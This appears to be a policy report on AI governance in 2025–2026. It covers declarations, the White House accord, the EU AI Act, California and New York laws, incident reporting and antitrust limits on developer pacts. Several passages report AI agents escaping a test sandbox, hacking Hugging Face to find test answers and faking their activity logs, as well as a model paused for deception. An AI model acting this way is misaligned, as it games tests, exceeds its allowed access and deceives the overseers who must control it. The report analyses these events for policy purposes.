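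The forum's six members were the six highest scorers on the White House commitments, averaging 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten companies. Most members earned a point for belonging to a body that shares information on risks, but one point out of 30 explains little of the gap. The forum may have helped its members by publishing guidance on keeping such commitments. It is at least as likely that members scored higher because they are the largest developers, which have the most staff and face the most scrutiny.

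Companies have been slower to share information with governments. Wang and colleagues found evidence that only OpenAI and Anthropic were sharing non-public information with a government by the end of 2024. Both did so through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. In 2026 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of a serious incident, although California law by then required large developers to report the most serious ones.

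## What AI declarations and accords have led to

Governments have endorsed principles for AI since 2019, long enough to see whether anything specific followed. Supporters of such texts hope that they prepare the way for firmer measures, as the Vienna Convention did for the Montreal Protocol. Critics suspect that they replace firmer measures, because a leader who has signed a declaration has something to announce and less reason to keep negotiating. There is evidence for both views, since some later measures have drawn on earlier texts and some politicians have cited such texts as a reason to do nothing more.

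### What laws took from the OECD

The OECD adopted its AI principles in May 2019, and 42 countries endorsed them. They are broad; one, for example, is that AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their lifecycle. A month later the G20, a group of large economies that includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from the OECD's.

Legislators copied the OECD's definition of an AI system more closely than any of its principles. The definition covers, roughly, any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The EU's AI Act, the Council of Europe convention, and state laws in Colorado and California all use nearly the same words. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act had instead defined AI by a list of programming techniques. The OECD and the EU probably influenced each other, since the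 OECD revised its definition in November 2023, while the EU was settling its own.

A company that sells in several countries spends less on lawyers when those countries' laws share a definition. But the definition only determines whether a law applies, and these laws impose very different duties.

The influence of the principles themselves is harder to trace, because dozens of documents from the same years contain similar ones. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix* sets the OECD's list beside the European Commission's ethics guidelines, also from 2019, and notes that the AI Act refers to the guidelines. The guidelines called for human oversight, among other things, and the Act turned this into a duty to design high-risk systems so that a person can override or stop them. This is probably the clearest case of a broad AI text preparing the way for a specific rule. It took five years,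 and the European Commission, which published the guidelines, also had the power to propose the law.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

In November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including China and the United States, agreed at Bletchley Park in England that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". According to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), they also agreed to support a network of scientific research and to hold further summits. Fortune (2023) found few firm commitments, but thought this might be expected of a first declaration among rivals.

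Britain announced its government institute for testing AI models the week before the Bletchley summit, and the United States announced its own during the summit. Sanger (2026) traces the American institute to an executive order that President Biden signed two days before the summit opened. The Bletchley declaration therefore caused neither institute, though people often credit Bletchley with them, and the summit may have hurried both governments along. The Trump administration has since renamed the American institute, which Sanger calls a bit player, while Britain's is far larger and more powerful. How an institute fares seems to depend more on its own government than on the declaration, which both governments signed.

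The summit did more to bring about the international scientific report. Governments at Bletchley backed a review of the evidence on AI risks, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and full editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. The report does not recommend policies, and nobody has to act on it. It may still help, because environmental regimes that improved knowledge of a problem also tended to do better at solving it.

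On the summit's second day, a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments should help test new models before release. This agreement was more specific than anything in the declaration. Politico reported the following April that several of the companies had not yet given Britain's institute access to their models before release. By the end of 2024, the British and American institutes had jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

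At the Seoul summit in May 2024, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. Later summits attracted more signatures but focused less on severe risks.

| Summit | Endorsed by | Position of the United States, Britain and China | Treatment of severe risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | All endorsed | Warned of catastrophic harm |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | Only China endorsed | Brief, general references to safety |
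| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries | All endorsed | Called for secure and trustworthy AI, with voluntary initiatives |

The United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit for different reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity about governance and did not deal adequately with national security. A single text was unlikely to satisfy both countries, since the Americans might have accepted a weaker one and the British a stronger one.

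Britain and the United States both signed the declaration in New Delhi, although Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, had just told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The declaration seems to have required little, since a government with this position could sign it. It relied on voluntary projects, such as a shared collection of tools for testing AI systems.

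France wanted investment and India wanted poorer countries to have access to AI, so both hosts would probably have shifted the agenda away from safety even without the need to win signatures. The Paris summit did lead to a foundation called Current AI, with initial funding of $400 million, but its purpose is to support AI in the public interest, not to restrain developers.

### Principles in favour of light regulation

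Shared principles can also discourage regulation. In September 2026, at a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina, the United States won unanimous support for its non-binding Carolina Principles. Business Standard reports that they call on governments to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI and to consider what is lost by delaying a useful product. They also ask governments to apply each sector's existing rules where they can and to write new ones only for genuinely novel problems, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026).

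All the members agreed, including China and Russia. Howard Lutnick, the American commerce secretary, said this took an "enormous amount of work". But the text may have required very little of them. The EU endorsed it without offering to close the AI Office, the new regulator already created under its AI Act. On the day the ministers agreed, Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, was still warning that governments would have to coordinate closely against attacks by rogue AI models.

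The ministers sent the principles for formal adoption to the G20's leaders, who meet near Miami on 14 and 15 December. As of 6 December, the text had only the ministers' support. It is uncertain whether the leaders will adopt any joint statement. The Rio Times' *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus* reports that G20 foreign ministers failed to agree on a joint text in October, mainly because some of their countries are on opposite sides in wars.

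Because such texts are not binding, a government can endorse several that have different aims. Besides the Carolina Principles, the intergovernmental texts of 2026 include a declaration on frontier AI that Finland and Norway led at the UN.

### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

After a summit in Washington in late September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and planned a dialogue on AI for November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Their agreement has a much narrower aim than the principles that 80 countries endorsed in New Delhi, and their two countries are home to most frontier developers.

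The September agreement was to create a channel, so much depended on the details. The nuclear hotline of 1963 needed little more than a teletype machine at each end. An AI channel also needs some shared understanding of what counts as an incident, and a government may hesitate to report one if doing so would reveal a weakness in its best model. Trump made clear that he would limit what he shared. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other", he told reporters, adding that the United States would not slow down.

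Earlier talks suggest that progress could be slow. Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva the following May. In November 2024 the two leaders declared that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Sanger calls this a pretty obvious baby step and reports that the Biden White House took about 18 months to get China to agree to that one sentence.

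Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, this time with Vladimir Putin. Adevărul's *Trump, Putin și Xi Jinping au adoptat o declarație în patru puncte* lists the four points of their joint declaration: UN reform, energy supplies, the immunity of officials, and nuclear risks. AI was not among them. This is weak evidence about the channel, since Russia does not belong to it, but the leaders missed an opportunity to show progress.

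### The White House accord

On 29 September, three days after Xi left Washington, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred name for AI. The text fills one page, plus another for signatures. It describes four layers of control for a company that trains and deploys frontier models:

1. Internal controls to monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
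2. An internal team to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from everyone above and make sure that the company acts on them.

Summaries of the accord, including those by Infosecurity Magazine and The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*, present these layers as things companies "should" do, wording that alone would make the accord a description of good practice. The accord's closing lines, quoted in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, are firmer: "each of our companies are committed to doing this". The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

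The National Law Review points out that the accord has no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of compliance. Each company can choose its own auditor, because the text sets no qualifications, tests or standard of independence. The company does not have to publish the auditor's findings. If the auditor reports a serious problem, the board committee must ensure that the company fixes it, but the accord does not require the company to stop using the model in the meantime.

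The auditor is also limited to assessing whether the controls "are operating as intended", which leaves the company to decide what the controls are meant to do. A company with modest controls would pass as long as they worked as intended. The chemical industry's outside audits had the same weakness.

Sanger thinks the accord goes beyond Biden's similar 2023 pledges in one respect, because companies agreed to embed outside experts who could blow the whistle. The passages in The Tribune are weaker, requiring "independent assessments" without placing assessors inside the company or giving them a right to warn the public.

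The companies assigned dates to the four layers at their 3 December meeting with the administration's AI task force. The first two columns below follow the table in Stan's report.

| Deadline | Commitment | What an outsider could see |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Little, unless the company describes the team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company publishes it |
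| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | The announcement |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Little, unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene a committee of independent directors to check whether the company is keeping the accord | Little, and a company that tried and failed would still have kept its word |

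The roadmap is the only item the public will certainly be able to check, and a company can announce one without having built any of the controls in it. The board meeting is the weakest promise, because the White House statement, as CNA (2026) quotes it, requires companies only to "aim" for it.

News reports have disagreed about the legal force of these dates. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* calls the deadlines binding, while Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor calling the accord "nonbinding". The dates made the accord more precise but did not create a legal duty. LaCasse also notes that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses a deadline.

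A company might still have reason to worry about breaking the accord. In June the US government temporarily barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, which showed that it could hurt a developer without passing a new law. The government has not threatened to do this to enforce the accord. But a company may be more likely to keep a promise to a government with such powers than the same promise to the public, even if both are voluntary.

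It will be hard to tell what the accord changes. Sanger reports that many of the executives at the signing lunch were already taking the steps they endorsed. At about the same time, OpenAI stopped work on a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it showed high levels of deception. OpenAI did not need an accord to make that decision, but if it had stopped work two months later, the White House could have presented the decision as the accord's first success.

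### The Dumfries House Principles

King Charles first brought AI executives together at Dumfries House, in Scotland, in September. They then worked on the principles with representatives of government and universities in confidential discussions run by the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity. Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia sent people to the launch at Buckingham Palace on 4 December. Microsoft and Amazon, which did not sign the White House accord, also sent people.

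Reports differ on whether the companies signed the principles. LaCasse refers to "signatories", and LBC's *Tech giants agree guiding principles for AI after roundtable with King* says the companies agreed on the text. Freedom Bunker's *‘Little Time To Lose’* (2026) reports that none formally signed, and that royal sources treated the companies' attendance and help with the drafting as signs of voluntary support. The foundation's own announcement, as carried by IT-Online (2026), supports Freedom Bunker's account. It describes the discussions and quotes several supporters, including George Osborne of OpenAI, but lists no signatories. The companies helped to write the principles and praised them, but that does not mean they signed them.

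The attendees were also less senior than at the White House. Six companies' leaders signed Trump's accord in person, while Anthropic sent its regional policy chief to the palace, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

The principles cover some things that the accord leaves out. One is that "technical power confers no right to govern". Another is that humans must actually make, and not just approve, any decision to kill or convict someone or to deny them care or liberty. A third is that developers and those who deploy AI should share responsibility for foreseeable harm. The document also calls for international agreement on red lines against AI-made biological weapons, AI that copies itself on its own, and attacks on critical systems.

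The accord mostly sets out how a company should check itself, but it doesn't define how much risk is too much. The Dumfries House Principles name some outcomes that nobody should allow but provide no way to check for them. A useful agreement would need both clear limits and a way to check them. An auditor could then test a model against those limits, instead of checking only whether a company's controls work as the company intended.

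### Whether broad texts prepare specific ones

The White House accord offers some support for the hope that general texts lead to specific ones. It had no dates in September and five by early December. It also includes the sentence "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", which suggests that not all the signatories meant it to prevent legislation. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord "a start", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

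The pledges that companies made to the Biden White House in July 2023 went further and led to a binding order. That October, just over three months later, Biden signed an executive order that required AI firms to report on the risks of their technology. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the pledges, told Sanger that the White House had known from the beginning that voluntary promises would not be enough. Trump cancelled the order when he returned to office in January 2025, about 15 months after Biden signed it.

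The critics can point to David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser until early 2026, who used the voluntary accord to argue against trying for something larger. He praised it as "far better than waiting years for some international agreement" that would probably never come. Trump, too, said the companies would be "policing each other", and he continues to oppose federal legislation.

This doesn't show that the accord replaced a law. Duball reports that Congress was already at an impasse, and Trump opposed new AI laws before he signed anything. The accord could have displaced legislation only if some bill had a realistic chance of passing without it. A better test will come in 2027, when Democrats lead the new Congress. If legislators who might have voted for audit requirements instead point to the auditors companies have already hired, the critics will have a stronger case.

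In some cases the broad text may have neither helped nor hindered the measure that followed, because the same events led to both. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke out of test environments and into other companies' systems, which would have pressed the White House to seek dated commitments even without the general accord in September. The ozone case was similar, since scientists discovered the Antarctic hole between the framework treaty and the protocol.

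So far, specific measures have usually followed when the people who endorsed the principles could take the next step themselves. The European Commission could propose a law, Biden could sign an order, and six companies could agree on dates with one government. When the next step needed the consent of many governments, a declaration usually led to another summit, a scientific report or another declaration. No intergovernmental declaration since 2019 has led to a treaty that limits which models a developer may train or release. That is partly because seven years is not very long for a treaty, and the convention on air pollution took six years to get its first limit.

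### The Manchester Compact

Britain wants to try again through the G20, whose presidency it takes over in 2027. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI was near a "tipping point" and proposed a Manchester Compact on AI safety. He wants G20 leaders to agree to it at their Manchester summit on 27 and 28 November 2027.

IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* lists four proposed safeguards. Humans should stay in control of AI systems and be able to intervene, developers should be open about risks and report incidents, independent experts should assess how well companies manage those risks, and the public should benefit. The safeguards on openness and independent assessment could easily become specific commitments, such as a duty to report a serious incident within a set number of days. Human control is harder to define, and public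 benefit could cover almost anything.

According to WSOC-TV's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026), Burnham wants leaders to "ratify" the agreement at the summit. G20 leaders normally issue political declarations, though "ratify" suggests a treaty, which would still need each country's approval afterwards. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish draft technical standards before the leaders meet near Miami, so the agreement may start with more detail than the Bletchley Declaration did.

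The G20 works by consensus, and its ministers have just endorsed principles that discourage new regulators. The two texts do not strictly conflict, since an existing agency could receive incident reports and a private auditor could do the assessments. But the American government would have to accept international expectations for its own developers, less than two years after it rejected global governance of AI in New Delhi.

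The National reports that Britain is also considering a regulatory "coalition of the willing". A smaller group could agree on stricter terms, and Schmidt and Ockenfels's work suggests starting with one. If the United States and China stayed out, however, the coalition would include few frontier developers. Its main leverage over the rest would be access to its members' markets, much as the Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to bring in countries that had refused to join.

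## What binding rules have changed for AI developers

The EU already uses access to its market as leverage. Its AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model there, wherever the company is based, and those companies' duties began in August 2025. California's law on frontier developers took effect in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois start in January 2027. These laws are too recent for researchers to study statistically, as they have studied treaties. But there was an early trial of the new rules in July 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a test and hacked another company.

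### The AI Act and its code

A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, like those behind ChatGPT. Under the EU's AI Act, every provider of such a model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with risks of large-scale harm, including biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. A model falls into this group by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

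The duty to deal with large-scale risks is binding but broad. Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. For example, the Act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", while the Code sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign can show that they obey the Act by following the Code, while others have to show this in some other way.

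Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the EU's Code of Practice. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and none of the leading Chinese developers is on the Commission's list of signatories. Meta refused to sign, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). Companies had a reason to sign because regulators were expected to give signatories less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Meta also gained less by refusing than it would have by refusing a purely voluntary pledge, because the Act's duties apply to it anyway.

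For the first year, the Commission could not investigate or fine anyone for breaking these duties. It gained those powers on 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). That year is a rough test of what a legal duty achieves without enforcement. Later that month, the Commission's AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal compliance talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of them may not have been late, because the Act gives models released before August 2025 until August 2027 to comply.

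The AI Office also asked developers of some of the most advanced models about their security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Mondaq dates these first requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. A company that gives misleading answers risks a fine, and the office can run its own evaluation of the model if the answers are insufficient.

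The maximum fine for a model provider is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could owe €1.2 billion. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), expects orders to correct problems to outnumber large fines in the first year. Politics may be one reason for caution, since President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies when the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law.

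Legislators can also postpone binding rules. An amending law known as the AI Omnibus delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, by 16 months to December 2027, but left the duties on general-purpose models in place.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, as companies had promised to do in Seoul, and to follow it. The requirement applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Violations carry fines of up to $1 million, according to CalMatters (2025). The law also protects employees who report dangers. Large developers must send the state a summary of any catastrophic risk assessments of their internally used models about every three months, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

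SB 53 lets each company decide what to put in its framework. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the law sets no particular standard and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. The largest American developers had already published frameworks, so the main change is that ignoring one is now illegal. A company may still rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

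Defenders of SB 53's approach call it "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes a dilemma for legislators, who may lock in bad rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions because they have most of the expertise, but requires them to disclose evidence that governments can check and use to write better rules later.

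When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Legislators then amended it to use the thresholds and much of the wording of California's law. The final version lets a new state office write further reporting rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Large developers must register with the state by 1 January 2027.

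| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days in the voluntary Code | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours, plus a report to law enforcement or a safety agency within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
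| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Illinois will also require independent audits, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* notes. In September 2026, California took the smaller step of creating a register of AI auditors and standards for their independence, as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports.

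### Reporting incidents before and after the law

Before these laws, a developer could usually decide whether to tell a government about losing control of a model. SB 53 requires developers to report any "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with their usual safety filters switched off. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the only service linking their test environment to the outside. They reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because they reasoned that it might have the answers to the test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. About 700 agents took part.

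OpenAI did not have to report any of this under SB 53. A state official told legislators in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. The law firm O'Melveny lists four kinds of incident that must be reported: theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that leads to death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. A catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth kind comes closest to describing the hack, because the agents faked parts of their activity logs. But KQED reports that the law excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running.

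The public therefore learned about the attack much as it would have before the law. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July, and OpenAI identified its own models as the cause five days later. OpenAI then let outside researchers investigate, but it limited them to events on 18 days and had them agree not to examine how well its safeguards had worked. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post.

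SB 53 may have produced other reports that the public has not seen, because the state will publish only an anonymised yearly summary, starting in January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether any company was complying.

New York's shorter deadline of 72 hours would probably not have helped. Its definition of a critical safety incident is almost the same as California's, so developers probably would not have had to report these incidents there either. The EU's broader wording might cover more, but one of the models was unreleased, and it is debatable whether the Act applies to a model not yet on the European market.

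The hack made stronger rules easier to pass. OpenAI, which had opposed a stricter California bill in 2024, asked the state to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered agencies to draw up new safety plans. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the order as reviving parts of the 2024 bill, which he had vetoed.

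### A treaty that is binding but broad

The Council of Europe's AI convention has changed even less for developers. It requires governments to uphold principles such as privacy, transparency and human dignity, to assess risks, and to provide remedies when AI violates human rights. But parties need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, and they can largely decide how to deal with private companies, as the earlier examples of Norway and Ukraine show.

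Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reports that the treaty includes no specific sanctions for governments that fail to comply. Parties must report on what they have done, can use a dispute settlement procedure, and can leave by giving notice.

The convention takes effect three months after five signatories, including at least three members of the Council of Europe, have ratified it. By October 2026, more than two years after the signing ceremony, only the EU had done so, and it is not a Council of Europe member. The convention was therefore not yet legally binding on anyone.

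### When a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

Older American consumer-protection laws may already apply to a company that makes a public promise about safety. These laws forbid companies from deceiving people about what they do, though they don't require companies to promise anything. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the national version. In 2012 it settled charges that Facebook had broken its privacy promises, and the settlement included a legal order. When the FTC later found that Facebook had violated the order, the company agreed to pay $5 billion. In September 2026 the FTC opened an inquiry that could lead to a similar case over AI, though an inquiry is not a finding that anyone has broken the law.

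California went further on 16 November, when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The first claim, under the state's Unfair Competition Law, alleges in part that OpenAI's assurances about safety and security were deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta argues that OpenAI told the public it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, yet missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. The second claim, that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, does not depend on the company's promises.

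In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replies that the state is singling it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". No court has ruled on either claim.

The investigation has already produced information that SB 53's reporting duty did not. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. These were not 80 separate cyberattacks. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office still says OpenAI has left detailed questions unanswered.

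The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents once, each defendant would owe only about $200,000, but it might instead count every person who was misled. Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI give up profits from the conduct and change how it works, which would matter more to a company of OpenAI's size.

Deception law gives companies another reason to prefer vague promises. A developer that promises a person will monitor every test at all times can lose in court if it leaves one unattended, but courts often dismiss phrases like "we take safety seriously" as mere advertising. A careful lawyer might so advise a company to promise less. SB 53 and the RAISE Act partly correct this by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework, although a company can still write one vaguely.

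A regulator can also obtain a promise in exchange for something the company wants. California attorney general Rob Bonta's approval of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring came with a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes the agreement, citing Politico.

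### Withdrawing models by order

The fastest binding action so far used export controls, the rules on what may be supplied to foreigners, rather than any agreed rule for AI developers. In June 2026 President Trump issued an order calling for a voluntary arrangement under which the government would see leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licence requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which it let Anthropic restore on 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports these events and argues that the result works like a licensing system.

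The Commerce Department used export controls to cut off access to two models for 19 days. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not order a general-purpose model off the market until August 2026. Export controls are therefore valuable in an emergency. But without published criteria, other developers cannot tell what they must do to avoid the same treatment, and outsiders cannot tell whether the government is treating companies alike. A government could also use the power against a company it dislikes for unrelated reasons.

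### Why developers cannot simply agree to slow down

In September 2026 the legislators who wrote the California, New York and Illinois laws urged developers to negotiate a joint framework for pacing AI development, with outsiders checking compliance. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes them saying that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. American antitrust law would be an obstacle to such a pact.

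Under the Sherman Act, courts treat a few kinds of agreement between rivals, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal without asking whether they did any good. They judge most other agreements by weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. A court could see a promise by rivals to hold back stronger models for six months as a limit on output. Executives could then face criminal charges, and customers could sue for three times their losses.

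Wanting to protect the public is not a defence under US antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court held that arguments against competition itself should be made to Congress. Authorities also have reason to be suspicious when rivals cooperate on technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required.

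Much safety cooperation is still lawful. Developers can usually warn each other about attacks, publish test methods, help write open technical standards and lobby together for a law. Exchanging release dates or product plans is legally riskier. Any developer can also delay a model on its own, even if it hopes others will follow. A company that is unsure about a plan can ask the Justice Department whether it would sue, though a favourable answer does not stop customers or state attorneys general from suing.

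The dispute in 2026 is over whether developers should get an antitrust exemption. Supporters argue that fear of lawsuits can discourage even lawful cooperation, and that a pact is useless if the company that would gain most from ending it can cite legal risk as a reason to leave. Opponents argue that the leading developers could use an exemption to agree on release dates, keep prices high or shut out a newcomer, all in the name of safety. Limiting the exemption to agreements that a public agency has approved and supervises would partly address that concern. The Defense Production Act already allows something similar, and the government used it during the pandemic to let medical suppliers coordinate.

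A statute that makes every developer wait avoids the problem altogether, because the companies have not agreed on anything.

### Objections to binding rules

Critics often warn that binding rules will soon be out of date. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, endorses Newsom's argument that AI rules should be based on evidence and on how people use a system. SB 53 supports the concern about outdated rules, since its reporting duty missed the best-known AI incident of 2026 within seven months of taking effect. But its drafters expected to revise it, and a state department must recommend updates every year (California Governor's Office, 2025), although legislators still have to adopt them. New York's new office can add some reporting requirements without returning to the legislature, and the EU can revise its Code without amending the Act. Voluntary pledges also go out of date, as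 Anthropic found when its tests could no longer show whether a model had crossed a threshold.

Rules can also favour large companies, which can spread the cost over more revenue. If complying costs $3 million a year, that is 0.6 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million and 30 percent for one with $10 million. California and New York therefore apply their heaviest duties only above $500 million. But a small company can build a dangerous model too. Newsom similarly argued when he vetoed the 2024 bill that covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". Legislators can reduce the burden on small companies by tying duties to dangerous capabilities instead of revenue, but someone must first test for those capabilities.

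The hardest objection to answer is that binding rules don't reach every developer. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that anyone can already download countless open models, many of them developed overseas. The EU can fine a foreign company that sells in Europe, and most large developers want European customers. It has much less power over a company that releases a model's weights for free and earns nothing in Europe. A rule about selling models also misses unreleased ones, and an unreleased model in California can still attack a company in Paris.

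## Proposed agreements among developers and how compliance could be checked

A rule that covers only some developers lets the others go faster, and company heads usually give this as their reason for not slowing down alone. In the autumn of 2026, several of them proposed rules for all frontier developers. They disagree about whether governments should enforce those rules, and much of what they propose depends on methods of checking compliance that are a few months old or don't exist yet.

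### From outside evaluators to federal law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was doing more and more of the work of building better AI, and OpenAI's agents had just attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet.

Amodei's September plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Second, developers in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where competition law stood in the way. Third, the United States and its allies would seek an agreement with China. Amodei allowed that the steps might happen out of order, but the first matters to the other two because without outside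 evaluators nobody could verify a promise about pace. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, without waiting for its rivals.

By the end of November Amodei wanted legislation. "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law", he wrote, in a line that VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, quote. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five elements for a federal law, which UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes roughly as follows:

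1. Developers assess a model's risks before training it and before using it internally, as well as before selling it, and report serious incidents publicly.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test models, and a regulator can block one that is too dangerous.
3. Independent evaluators work inside each company.
4. A much stronger new model may not help to build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days, a period that an agency could extend.
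5. Developers may not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability without adequate safeguards. An agency sets the levels.

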